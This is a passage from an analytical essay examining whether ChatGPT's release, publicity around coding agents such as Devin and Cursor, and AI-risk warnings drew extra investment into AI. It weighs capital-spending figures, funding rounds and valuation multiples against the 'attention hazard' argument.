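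Later accounts suggest that the true figure was nearer the bottom of Habryka's range or below it. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $155 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). That excludes salaries but includes Amazon's warehouses and much ordinary computing. If total AI investment that year was $100 billion, an extra $10 billion would be 10 per cent, and Christiano might not have agreed so readily.

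Christiano also withdrew one of his own objections. He had listed other influences on AI investment, such as the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders and the surprising effectiveness of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. If each had an effect as large as the one Habryka claimed for ChatGPT, he thought, together they would explain far more variation than there was. He then pointed out that the variances, or squared effects, have to add up to the total variation, rather than the effects themselves.

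Suppose that 100 independent events are each equally likely to raise or lower investment by $10 billion. Most of their effects will usually cancel out, so the total change will be far smaller than the $1 trillion that would result if they all went the same way. The variance of the total is 100 times 10 squared, or 10,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from its average, is the square root of that, or $100 billion. Each event explains only 1 per cent of the variance, although its effect is a tenth of the standard deviation.

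If Habryka's $50 billion and $125 billion are standard deviations, ChatGPT needs to account for only 0.6 to 4 per cent of the variance due to products to have added $10 billion, rather than 8 to 20 per cent. This makes $10 billion possible, but it isn't evidence that the figure is right. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent, but ChatGPT would not have existed without OpenAI or the transformer.

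### One week or sixteen

The two still disagreed about how much sooner the extra money would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Christiano guessed that a lasting increase of 2 to 5 per cent would bring it forward by one or two weeks, and a one-year increase by less than a week. Taking everything into account, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks.

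Much of the difference came from what Habryka expected the money to buy. He had guessed that a dollar spent directly on AGI research speeds up that research ten times as much as a dollar spent on applications, such as a chatbot for a bank's customers. He thought much of the money ChatGPT attracted would go to AGI research, so he counted it as three to five times as harmful as other AI money. Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 4 weeks by 3 to 5 gives 3 to 20 weeks, a range that includes Habryka's whole estimate. This multiplier alone could explain the disagreement, and Habryka said he was hugely uncertain about it.

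He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a very large difference to the race between companies. He worried most about the number of companies taking part. He considered Microsoft and Google much less careful than the existing AGI laboratories, and thought that governments would find AI harder to regulate once both were committed to it. Christiano also suggested that new entrants might matter more than the lost weeks. A commenter replied that large companies sometimes welcome regulation, because they can afford to comply and their smaller competitors can't.

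Christiano had another reason to expect a small effect. If people underestimate AI for longer, investment grows more slowly at first, but faster once they realise their mistake. A month's delay in 2023 might therefore shrink to a week or two by the time AGI arrived. He also thought a sudden late rise would be more dangerous than a gradual one, since most useful safety work would involve systems close to the dangerous ones.

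### Turning weeks into dollars

A simple model shows how a shift in time relates to an amount of money. Suppose that spending multiplies by a factor G every year. In t years it will be G to the power t times what it is now. If publicity moves the whole path forward by t years, companies spend today what they would otherwise have spent t years from now:

new spending = old spending × G^t

G can be estimated from the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which spend far more on buildings and equipment than other technology companies. They spent $416 billion in 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their plans for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion after third-quarter results. Using the midpoint, G is 730/416, or about 1.75. Four weeks is 0.077 of a year, so moving the path forward by four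 weeks would multiply spending by 1.75^0.077, or 1.044. This is an increase of about 4.4 per cent, or $32 billion a year at the 2026 level. Slightly older figures, $410 billion for 2025 and $725 billion for 2026, give 4.5 per cent.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, made a separate estimate using company filings and included a fifth company, Oracle. It found that capital spending grew by 72 per cent a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025. At that rate, spending grows by 4.2 per cent in four weeks.

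Conversely, an extra sum that raises spending by a fraction x is equivalent to a shift of t = log(1 + x) ÷ log G. In 2026 an extra $10 billion would be 1.4 per cent of the four companies' spending, equivalent to about nine days. But Habryka and Christiano were discussing 2023, when $10 billion was a much larger share. The table uses the four companies' spending growth from 2023 to 2024 for all the 2023 rows.

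| Yearly spending before the extra $10 billion | Growth factor (G) | Equivalent shift |
|---|---|---|
| $730bn (four companies, 2026) | 1.75 | 9 days |
| $155bn (four companies, 2023) | 1.62 | 47 days |
| $200bn (Habryka's low guess for all AI, 2023) | 1.62 | 37 days |
| $500bn (Habryka's high guess for all AI, 2023) | 1.62 | 15 days |

By Habryka's totals, $10 billion moves spending forward by about two to five weeks. That is close to Christiano's one to four weeks, but Christiano was estimating the effect on when AGI arrives. That also depends on researchers and ideas, so spending money a month earlier doesn't necessarily bring research forward by a month.

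The model assumes that companies permanently reach every level of spending four weeks sooner. This would be a lasting increase, which Christiano distinguishes from a single year's increase. A company that buys its 2024 computers in 2023 and then buys fewer in 2024 has raised its spending for only one year. If Christiano was right that delayed investment later catches up, the four-week shift would shrink over time.

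Growth won't stay constant either. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives forecasts for the largest data-centre companies of about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and $1.2 trillion in 2028. At that growth rate, about 9 per cent a year, bringing spending forward by four weeks would raise a year's total by only 0.7 per cent. The slower spending grows, the less publicity adds by bringing it forward, and it adds nothing if spending is flat.

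Supply and cash also limit how fast companies can spend. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its plan for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. More excitement about AI would not have made them deliver sooner. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds SpaceX to the four companies and puts planned spending at up to $828 billion. Four of the five spent more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter than their operations brought in, so any further increase would probably require borrowing or selling shares.

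The model doesn't show who spends the money or on what, which were Habryka's main concerns. It also treats all capital spending as AI spending, though Epoch AI notes that companies don't disclose the exact share that goes to AI. Adding start-up funding to the total could count some money twice. If a start-up raises $1 billion and pays it to Microsoft for computing, that money may help pay for a data centre that is already in Microsoft's figures.

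### What Microsoft was already discussing

Microsoft officially announced its new investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023, less than eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023) put it at $10 billion, the same figure as Habryka's. The dates alone don't show that the whole deal was a response to ChatGPT.

Microsoft and OpenAI had already been discussing the deal for months by 10 January, according to Fortune (2023). Fortune also relays a report by the news site Semafor that documents sent to investors gave the end of 2022 as the target for completing it. Coinspeaker's *Microsoft in Talks Regarding $10B Investment in ChatGPT Creator* cites a report in The Information that Microsoft was negotiating in October for a larger stake. Coinspeaker is a weak, second-hand source, but October fits the other dates. Microsoft also knew OpenAI well, having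 invested $1 billion in it in 2019.

Microsoft would very probably have invested again without ChatGPT, though perhaps less or at a lower price. Press reports put OpenAI's valuation at nearly $20 billion before the release, and Semafor's report in January put it at about $29 billion. Christiano thought it unlikely that ChatGPT's reception added $10 billion to the valuation. The whole increase was about $9 billion, and some of it may have come from what investors knew about GPT-4.

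A higher valuation didn't necessarily give OpenAI more to spend. Coinspeaker reports that OpenAI planned to let employees and early investors sell shares at the $29 billion valuation to venture firms including Thrive Capital and Founders Fund. The sellers would keep the money. Microsoft's proposed $10 billion would go to OpenAI itself, but over several years, so OpenAI could not have spent it all in 2023.

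### Google's code red

Google's response better supports Habryka's idea of a race. Its managers declared a "code red" over the threat to its search engine. Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, held a series of meetings on AI strategy and upended the work of numerous groups. Google reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop AI products before a conference expected in May. It also asked its founders for help, according to Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*.

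Google already had its own large language models, so it had little to learn from ChatGPT about whether the technology worked. It did learn that a great many people wanted to use a chatbot. This alarmed Google, which earns its money from advertisements beside search results, because someone who gets a perfect answer has no reason to click on them. Google was therefore responding to ChatGPT's popularity, which is hard to separate from the publicity that helped produce it.

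At first, Google mostly moved people it was already paying. This would hardly show up in an estimate of total investment, but it could still speed up AI products. It is less clear that the moves sped up AGI, because a researcher who spends six months getting a chatbot ready for a conference may do less basic research. That possibility counts against Habryka's view that the effort ChatGPT attracted was unusually well aimed at AGI. Moving Trust and Safety staff could also be harmful if it left fewer people to check the products.

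According to Platformonomics, Google's spending on infrastructure didn't speed up noticeably until more than a year after ChatGPT's release. It then rose by 63 per cent in 2024, but some of that increase was overdue because Google had put off replacing equipment for several years.

The competition between OpenAI and Google outlasted the first excitement. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own code red. In a memo reported by Goldman (2025), Altman promised a model that would beat Google's Gemini 3 and admitted that ChatGPT still needed major improvements.

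### Spending before and after the release

Capital spending fell slightly in 2023, when it might have jumped if ChatGPT had quickly added a large sum to AI investment. The table's figures up to 2025 are from Vanguard, and the last row is from Fitzgerald.

| Year | Capital spending by the largest data-centre companies | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $131bn | +35% |
| 2022 | $159bn | +21% |
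| 2023 | $154bn | −3% |
| 2024 | $241bn | +56% |
| 2025 | $416bn | +73% |
| 2026 (planned) | $720–740bn | +73% to +78% |

This doesn't rule out Habryka's estimate. An extra $10 billion would be about 6 per cent of the 2023 total, so without ChatGPT, spending might have fallen by 9 per cent instead of 3. But the total doesn't show that ChatGPT made this difference.

Microsoft's spending rose by 45 per cent in 2023. Meta cut its spending that year, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, did so for the first time. Amazon's total spending also fell, according to Platformonomics (2025), before rising by 57 per cent in 2024. All these companies knew about ChatGPT, but only Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and supplier of computing, spent much more straight away. This suggests that people's use of ChatGPT and OpenAI's need for computers to train and run its models mattered more at first than general excitement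 about AI.

Excitement may have had more influence later, since data centres take a long time to plan and build. If spending had kept growing by 21 per cent a year after 2022, it would have been about $193 billion in 2023, $234 billion in 2024 and $284 billion in 2025. Actual spending was $32 billion below this path in 2023 and 2024 combined, then $132 billion above it in 2025. By this measure, ChatGPT could appear to have added nothing by the end of 2024 but about $100 billion by the end of 2025.

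Neither conclusion would be justified. By 2025 companies had much better models to sell, and many more customers for them, than in 2022. Some of those customers came because of ChatGPT, but Christiano's question is whether they would have come a few months later without it. It is reasonable to guess that ChatGPT added a few per cent to investment in 2023, mostly by bringing forward spending that would have happened later. The figures are too crude to confirm this, and they don't support attributing most of the later boom to ChatGPT's release.

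Venture funding is harder to use. *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* (Mathews and Kahn, 2023) says ChatGPT had helped create a "fervor among investors" for generative AI, which produces text or images, but gives no totals for the months before and after. A comparison of those months would need to treat Microsoft's deal separately, because the deal would count as funding after ChatGPT even though the talks began before, and its $10 billion could hide a fall in funding for other start-ups.

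November 2022 is also a poor choice for the date when publicity began. By the time of Google's code red, more than 3 million people had used DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. The same problem affects the academic comparison of start-ups before and after ChatGPT, because some investors had probably become interested in generative AI through image generators before they used a chatbot.

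## What drew money to code generation, 2022 to 2026

Companies that sell coding tools often disclose their revenue when they announce new funding. So for code generation, unlike for ChatGPT, we can sometimes see whether publicity, customers or investors came first. The table lists the main events from 2024 onwards, with revenue as a yearly rate.

| Period | Publicity | Revenue | Funding | What moved first |
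|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Cognition demonstrates Devin (March) | Devin: $1m (September) | Cognition's valuation passes $2bn | Publicity |
| 2025 | Andrej Karpathy coins "vibe coding" and Anthropic launches Claude Code (both February) | Devin: $73m (June); Cursor: over $500m (June), about $1bn (November) | Cursor raises $900m (June) and $2.3bn (November) | Unclear |
| January–February 2026 | OpenAI advertises Codex at the Super Bowl (February) | Codex: $1bn (January); Claude Code: $2.5bn (February) | Anthropic raises $30bn (February) | Revenue |
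| March–May 2026 | SpaceX says it may buy Cursor (April) | Use of Devin climbs from March; Cognition: $492m (May) | Cognition raises over $1bn (May) | Use of the product |

Dated events are a cruder measure of attention than the search counts that Que and Zhang used, because they miss interest that builds gradually. The two years before Devin are also hard to judge. GitHub began charging for Copilot in June 2022, and Replit, which lets people write and run programs in a web browser, reached a valuation of $1 billion in 2023, according to Mint. Without a revenue figure, though, the valuation doesn't show whether customers or excitement attracted investors.

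### Devin before it had customers

Cognition demonstrated Devin in March 2024 and called it the first AI software engineer. The launch made the company known around the world, according to The Tech Portal. Investors valued it at a few hundred million dollars soon after and at more than $2 billion by the end of the year.

Cognition had hardly any revenue. Its chief executive, Wu (2025), reports in *Funding, growth, and the next frontier of AI coding agents* that Devin's annual recurring revenue was $1 million in September 2024. (Annual recurring revenue is close to run-rate revenue, but leaves out one-off sales.) A valuation of $2 billion was about 2,000 times that revenue.

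Devin attracted publicity first, then funding, then customers. It was also an early attempt at the kind of system that Not Relevant presents as most worrying. Devin is the industry's strongest evidence that publicity affects investment.

Investors had other reasons to be interested, though. The founding team included people from DeepMind and Waymo and several medallists from an international programming competition, according to Observer's *Startup Behind Goldman Sachs’ First ‘A.I. Employee’ Valued at $10B* (2025). The demonstration was also evidence about the technology, though not very strong. Wu now says that Devin was mostly "still a very junior engineer" at launch, and that it wasn't clear his plan would ever work.

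An investor didn't need to believe that Cognition would succeed. If it had a 4 per cent chance of becoming worth $50 billion and would otherwise be worth nothing, $2 billion was a fair price. A demonstration that raised the chance from 1 per cent to 4 per cent would justify raising the price from $500 million to $2 billion, even if the company had made no sales.

The valuation also overstates how much research the publicity funded. Wu says that by September 2025 Cognition's net burn (spending minus income) was under $20 million over its entire history. Even if publicity raised the valuation in 2024, most of the investors' money was still unspent eighteen months after the demonstration.

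### "Vibe coding" and the boom of 2025

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, coined the phrase "vibe coding" in February 2025. It means telling an AI system what you want in plain English and accepting the program it writes without reading it closely. Anthropic launched Claude Code, an agent that carries out programming tasks from the command line, in the same month. The phrase spread quickly, and the dictionary publisher Collins made it word of the year in November.

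The products came before the phrase. Replit had introduced an agent that builds complete applications in 2024, and Lovable, a Swedish company with a similar product, launched in November of that year. Devin's recurring revenue was already growing too, and reached $73 million in June 2025. (*Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation*, from The Next Web, gives only $37 million for May 2025. Either revenue doubled in a month or the two figures measure different things.)

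In January 2026 Mint wrote that vibe coding had "triggered a fundraising frenzy" in India and the United States over the previous six months. The Indian start-ups it lists had raised about $139 million since about July 2025, including $93 million that Emergent raised in two rounds four months apart. The fashionable label could well have helped such young companies raise money. But even if it accounted for the full $139 million, that is only 6 per cent of the $2.3 billion that Cursor raised in a single round in November 2025.

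Cursor, an American company, sells a program for writing code with AI built into it. When it raised $900 million in June 2025 at a valuation of $9.9 billion, it said that its run-rate revenue had passed $500 million, which gives a multiple of just under 20. By November its revenue was about $1 billion and its valuation $29.3 billion, so the multiple had risen to about 29. (Mint gives $23.3 billion, probably a slip. The higher figure is Bloomberg's, which PYMNTS's *Cursor Seeks $50 Billion Valuation to Grow AI Coding Assistant* (2026) repeats.)

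Cursor's revenue doubled in five months while its valuation tripled, so investors were paying about 50% more for each dollar of revenue. Excitement about vibe coding could explain the increase, but so could greater confidence that revenue would keep growing. Revenue did keep growing, and passed $2 billion by February 2026.

The order of events is clearer at the start of 2026. OpenAI advertised Codex, its coding agent, during the Super Bowl in February. Sacra, a firm that estimates private companies' revenue, estimates in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* that Codex was already earning $1 billion a year in January. The advertisement may have brought in more customers, but it can't have caused that earlier revenue.

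Claude Code became generally available in May 2025 and had run-rate revenue of $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to PYMNTS. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion, and attributed investors' interest partly to its strength in coding and in AI for businesses. Anthropic had a reason to credit its products rather than fashion, but $2.5 billion a year is a lot of revenue for a product that had been generally available for less than a year. Investors putting in that much money would also have asked to see the figures.

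### Cognition's revenue and its price

Cognition announced three funding rounds in 2026 and gave a revenue figure with each. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) covers the May round, and its *Do it all with Devin* (2026) covers the September round. CNA's *AI startup Cognition valued at $78 billion in $3 billion funding round* gives the December figures.

| Date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Multiple |
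|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2bn | $1m | about 2,000 |
| September 2025 | $10.2bn | more than $146m | less than 70 |
| May 2026 | $26bn | $492m | about 53 |
| September 2026 | $48bn | almost $900m | just over 53 |
| December 2026 | $78bn | more than $1.4bn | less than 56 |

The valuation is revenue times the multiple, so its growth has two parts. Splitting the growth in dollars is awkward, because the answer depends on which part one counts first. Between May and December the valuation rose by $52 billion. If revenue had grown first, at the old multiple, it would have added $48 billion and the higher multiple the remaining $4 billion. If the multiple had risen first, it would have added only $1.4 billion, leaving $50.6 billion for revenue. Logarithms avoid the problem because they turn multiplication into addition:

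log(growth in valuation) = log(growth in revenue) + log(growth in multiple)

Cognition's valuation tripled while its revenue grew by a factor of 2.85, so its multiple, the ratio of valuation to revenue, grew by a factor of 1.05. In natural logarithms, 1.099 = 1.046 + 0.053, so revenue accounts for about 95 per cent of the growth and the higher multiple for about 5 per cent. The 5 per cent may be too high, because Cognition said only that its revenue exceeded $1.4 billion, and at $1.48 billion the multiple would not have changed.

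In *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple*, Dina (2026) also observed that investors in the September round didn't pay more for each dollar of revenue than before. People who think a market is in a bubble usually point to a rise in that multiple. Dina adds that 53 times revenue is still an extraordinary price and that nobody has audited Cognition's figures. One good month can also inflate run-rate revenue.

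Cognition's multiple in the September 2025 round was less than 70. Press accounts of the round often quote revenue of $73 million, which would make the multiple 140 and imply that it then fell by more than half, but that revenue was for Devin alone, in June. Cognition bought what remained of Windsurf in July, and Wu says that this more than doubled its recurring revenue, so the total was more than $146 million. He also says that recurring revenue from business customers grew by over 30 per cent in the seven weeks after the purchase. If all of Cognition's revenue had grown by 30 per cent from $146 million, the multiple would have been about 54, almost exactly what investors paid the following May.

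After 2024, Cognition's valuation followed its revenue fairly closely. The company had raised more than $2.5 billion by the end of the May round, and it then raised over $2 billion in September and over $3 billion in December. Roughly four-fifths of the total arrived in 2026, when the company already had hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

### After SpaceX's announcement

This is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that investors became more interested in Cognition after SpaceX said it could buy Cursor. SpaceX made its announcement on 21 April 2026, five weeks before Cognition's $26 billion round. If the news raised the multiple, it had probably done so by May, and the steady multiple afterwards would mean only that the effect lasted.

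September 2025 is a better starting point for this question because it came before the announcement. Cognition's multiple was probably at least as high then as in May, so the announcement does not seem to have raised it above its earlier level. The announcement may still have kept Cognition's multiple from falling as Cursor's had. Cursor was planning a round in March at a valuation of $50 billion, about 25 times revenue, down from 29 times in November.

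Use of Devin was also rising before the announcement. A chart reproduced by The Decoder shows weekly sessions climbing steeply from March. WinBuzzer's *Cognition Raises $1B as AI Coding Agent Devin Revenue Nears $492M* (2026) mentions six months of 50 per cent monthly growth before the May round, but that rate can't apply to all of Cognition's revenue. It would have multiplied revenue by 11.4, from a starting point of about $43 million, which is less than Devin alone brought in during June 2025. The rate probably refers to businesses' use of Devin, which Cognition says had grown more than tenfold since the start of the year.

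SpaceX's price for Cursor was 30 times Cursor's revenue, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026). At that multiple, Cognition would have been worth about $15 billion in May and $42 billion in December. Its investors valued it at nearly twice as much, so they didn't simply copy SpaceX's multiple, though SpaceX's enthusiasm may have influenced them.

They may also have hoped that SpaceX would make another offer. *Five days after buying Cursor for $60bn, SpaceX tried to buy Cognition* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August and had approached Cognition by 19 August. Wu replied publicly that his company was "not for sale and we haven't been talking". By then Cognition was in early talks with investors at a valuation of at least $40 billion. Like the price of Cursor, the prospect of a second offer was both publicity and useful commercial information.

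Most of the $60 billion that SpaceX agreed to pay for Cursor was not investment in capabilities. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B*, reports that SpaceX would pay in its own shares, which go to Cursor's owners rather than to research. Cursor's backers had put a little over $3 billion into the company since its launch, so counting the purchase price as investment in code generation would overstate their funding about twentyfold.

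Lovable's figures are less complete. Its valuation doubled from $6.6 billion in December 2025 to $13.3 billion in August 2026, according to Business Standard. ZDNet Korea gives its recurring revenue as $200 million in November, $300 million in January and $400 million in February, so the December valuation was between 22 and 33 times recurring revenue. If revenue was still at least $400 million in August, the multiple was at most about 33 then, and revenue growth could explain the whole increase in valuation, but outsiders can't be sure without the August revenue.

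Replit's valuation also tripled, from $3 billion in September 2025 to $9 billion in March 2026. The company was aiming for $1 billion of recurring revenue by the end of 2026, but a target is weak evidence of what investors were paying for.

### Investors who had already found the field

Most of the firms that led the largest rounds had already invested in code generation, whereas an attention hazard should bring in investors who are new to it. Andreessen Horowitz and Accel first invested in Cognition when they led its September 2026 round, but Mint lists both among Cursor's backers in June 2025. Lux Capital and 8VC had led an earlier Cognition round before they helped lead the one in May. Khosla Ventures, one of the leaders in December, had invested in Codota in 2017, long before the phrase "vibe coding" existed.

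Publicity might still have influenced what these firms did next, by changing how large they expected the market to become or by making them afraid to own only one of the likely winners. Cadena 3's *Cognition alcanza una valoración de $48 mil millones* calls it odd that Andreessen Horowitz led a round in one of Cursor's competitors after profiting greatly from Cursor's sale. It seems less odd if the firm had learned from Cursor how quickly such a company's revenue can grow.

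The September round also included more than thirty other firms. One was T. Rowe Price, which mainly invests ordinary savers' money in shares and bonds and would have had less reason to follow coding tools in 2022. An equal split of the $2 billion would have been only about $50 million per investor. Some of these firms probably relied on the judgement of Andreessen Horowitz and Accel, and copying was most likely among them. But a popular company can turn investors away, so it might have raised just as much without a few of these followers.

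### What a steady multiple can hide

Publicity could have caused more than 5 per cent of Cognition's growth even though the calculation attributes 95 per cent to revenue, because publicity can bring in customers and the calculation counts what they pay as revenue. Suppose that 30 per cent of Cognition's revenue in December came from customers who would never have tried Devin without the press coverage. Without them, revenue would have been $980 million instead of $1.4 billion. At the same multiple, the company would have been worth about $55 billion, or $23 billion less, yet the calculation would show no effect from publicity.

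Publicity may explain Devin's early revenue growth. Sacra's *Cognition* says that revenue up to June 2025 grew mainly because individual developers and small teams signed up by themselves. Without a salesperson to tell them about Devin, they had to hear of it elsewhere, and a famous demonstration is an obvious source. Publicity is less likely to explain why Mercedes-Benz or Citi kept using Devin, because a large company can measure whether the work gets done.

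Investment can also raise revenue directly. Suppose a coding company spends $120 on computing to serve a customer who pays $100. With $200 million of investors' money to cover the losses, it could make $1 billion of sales. At 53 times revenue, those sales would add $53 billion to its valuation, which it could use to raise more money. The multiple would stay the same, and revenue would seem to attract the funding even though the funding had partly produced the revenue.

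Cognition's finances don't clearly fit this pattern. Cadena 3, citing The Information, reports that the company's cash burn could reach $800 million in 2026, whereas Wu put its total up to September 2025 at less than $20 million. But much of the increase is for a cluster of Nvidia servers that costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Cognition is training its own model to reduce what it pays OpenAI and Anthropic. This spending is an investment in capabilities rather than a discount for customers, although the two are hard to separate if the same servers also run the product.

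A supplier can create a similar loop by investing in its customers. Dina reports that Nvidia took part in the September round while also using Devin to design chips. Cognition's announcement lists many investors but names Nvidia only as a customer. If Nvidia did invest, some of its money could have returned to it as payment for servers, and some of Cognition's revenue would have come from a shareholder. That revenue would be a less independent sign of demand, though Nvidia is only one of many customers.

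The multiple can also stay steady while investors' expectations change. According to Cadena 3, The Information expected Cognition's annual revenue to reach $4 billion to $5 billion by the end of 2026. September's $48 billion valuation was only about 11 times the midpoint of that forecast. By early December, run-rate revenue was $1.4 billion, about a third of the forecast. If the September investors had believed the forecast, the next buyers would probably have paid a lower multiple, but they paid a slightly higher one. Perhaps nobody who saw the accounts had believed it. Otherwise, something besides revenue was keeping the price up, and SpaceX's interest in the industry is a plausible explanation.

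Cognition could settle part of this question by publishing how many customers joined in the weeks after each burst of publicity and how many of them were still paying six months later. If most of those who joined after the Devin demonstration soon left, publicity added little lasting revenue. If they stayed and spent more each year, the effect could be much larger than one would infer from the small change in the multiple.

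### What moved the AI companies

The start-ups' funding is small compared with what the largest companies spend. Cognition raised over $6 billion in 2026, less than 1 per cent of the roughly $730 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend on buildings and equipment that year. The share meant for code generation is not public, but even a twentieth would be more than $36 billion. The big companies' reasons for investing in code generation therefore probably matter more than the venture funds'.

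Competitors' success was one reason companies put money into code generation. Anthropic supplied models to Cursor before launching Claude Code as a competing product, so it could see from its own sales how much Cursor's customers wanted AI that writes code. According to Sacra, Claude Code's revenue passed Cursor's in late 2025. Cursor then declared a state of emergency and prioritised training its own model.

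Sacra also says that Claude Code's growth prompted OpenAI to launch Codex, but its dates only weakly support this. It cites Claude Code's revenue in late 2025 and February 2026, but Codex was already earning $1 billion a year in January, so it must have launched earlier. It is more plausible that Claude Code's growth persuaded OpenAI to spend more on Codex.

OpenAI wanted a bigger coding business by mid-2025, when it tried to buy Windsurf. Observer reports that complications with Microsoft got in the way. Google then made its own deal with Windsurf for a reported $2.4 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2025), paying mainly for people and technology that a competitor also wanted. Google also bought shares in coding start-ups, including Cursor in November 2025, and its parent company's investment fund, CapitalG, helped lead Lovable's round in December. These investments were a hedge, since Google makes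 coding tools that compete with both companies.

AI companies also have reason to invest in code generation because their own programmers use it. Anthropic said when it launched Claude Code that its staff already depended on it, and Google's Sundar Pichai told investors in October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code. If an AI company had 2,000 researchers and engineers who each cost $500,000 a year, or $1 billion in total, a system that made them 10 per cent more productive would be worth about $100 million a year to the company, excluding subscription revenue. It would be worth more if it also brought the next model forward by a month.

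This motive matters for Not Relevant's argument because it is an early form of AI helping to improve AI. It also owes little to outside publicity, as did GitHub's early use of Copilot among its own developers. Statements about motives may be unreliable, however, because an executive who had followed a fashion would be unlikely to tell shareholders so, and a company that sells coding tools benefits from saying that its own engineers rely on them.

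xAI's admissions are more convincing because they were embarrassing. The company, which makes the Grok chatbot, merged with SpaceX in February 2026. Elon Musk told a conference that spring that "Grok is currently behind in coding", and The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up* treats this as the apparent trigger for a reorganisation of the company. Some of xAI's own staff were using Anthropic's Claude for coding instead of Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026).

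xAI responded by hiring two of Cursor's senior leaders, as Woo and Wayt, in *XAI Hires Two Senior Leaders From Cursor to Catch Up on Coding*, reported. The agreement with Cursor followed in April. Liberal.gr's *SpaceX* relays SpaceX's explanation that it wanted to combine Cursor's product, and its popularity with expert programmers, with the enormous computer that xAI uses to train models. Cursor had its own reason to agree. Cadena 3 says that investors familiar with its finances blamed the sale largely on a severe shortage of computing.

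SpaceX may also have wanted Cursor to help it attract investors. It was about to go public, hoping to raise $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, and a prominent coding business would have helped it present itself as an AI company. If so, the publicity that code generation had already received made Cursor more valuable to SpaceX, much as a dotcom name once attracted buyers of shares. It is impossible to tell how much of the $60 billion was for this purpose.

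xAI released its first coding agent, Grok Build, in May 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) describes it as an attempt to catch up in a lucrative market. By then more than two years had passed since the Devin demonstration and fifteen months since Karpathy coined "vibe coding". xAI had billions of dollars to spend and an owner who follows such news closely. If publicity alone could make a company like that invest heavily in coding, it should have done so in 2024 or 2025, before Grok had fallen behind.

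## Do warnings attract money as advertising does?

Cognition and OpenAI publicised their coding systems to win customers. Not Relevant warned people about such systems, but a warning like this could attract investors rather than put them off. Anyone who believes that a technology could take over the world must also believe that it is powerful, and investors and governments want to buy powerful technology.

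### The competition frame and the caution frame

In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes how a warning can go wrong. He imagines trying to make a friend care about AI risk. He starts with the claim that AI could be extremely powerful within the friend's lifetime, because the friend won't worry about AI otherwise. This claim is also easier to understand than the reasons why building AI too quickly could be dangerous. The friend accepts this claim, doesn't take in the rest, and rushes off to help the right people or the right country build AI first.

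The friend has adopted what Karnofsky calls the competition frame, in which the main question is who builds powerful AI first. In the caution frame, a race could leave everyone worse off, because the AI systems might develop dangerous goals or people might fight over the power the systems give them. People in the caution frame would discourage governments and investors from "shoveling money into AI research", while people in the competition frame would want more investment in the countries and laboratories they trust. Karnofsky sees merit in both frames but fears that most people will overrate the competition frame.

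He writes that he has seen this happen in "multiple significant instances" but that he shouldn't give examples. He was well placed to see it, but without names or dates nobody can check whether the people involved would have joined the race anyway.

Karnofsky worries most about governments, especially national security officials, because he thinks they are preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries. The American and British spending that followed Japan's Fifth Generation project supports this worry better than his unnamed cases do. But Japan was boasting about its plans rather than warning of danger, so it gave other countries no reason to be cautious.

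An investor can fully believe a warning and still invest. A fund that puts $20 million into a coding company gets a share of any profit, but its money hardly changes the chance of a catastrophe, which would harm everyone. A warning is more likely to deter investors if it makes them expect new laws or lawsuits, which would cost them money directly.

### Critics who repeat the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that both depends on a technology's hype and adds to it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on the regulation of "Impossible AI", gives the example of software that supposedly recognises people's emotions. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. Saying so means accepting the manufacturers' claim that the software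 works, which could help them sell it to employers.

Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applies the idea to predictions of AI doom. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* makes a similar argument about Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who both warned of an AI apocalypse. According to the article, the warnings kept their names in the press and helped them look like visionaries, though both men may have been sincere.

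The same article gives an example of a frightening story about code generation that could also attract customers. The YouTuber Tom Scott had doubted that chatbots were much use until he asked ChatGPT for help with a programming problem. It wrote the code in a few seconds, though he had to tidy it up, and he called his video "I tried using AI. It scared me". A programmer who watched it might share his alarm and still open an account.

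Vinsel's complaint is strongest when the critic repeats a false claim. Emotion recognition may not work at all, but Scott's code did, and viewers could try the same thing themselves. Programmers in April 2022 could also test Copilot, but they couldn't test systems that write whole software projects. Not Relevant's warning about those systems is therefore more open to the charge of criti-hype.

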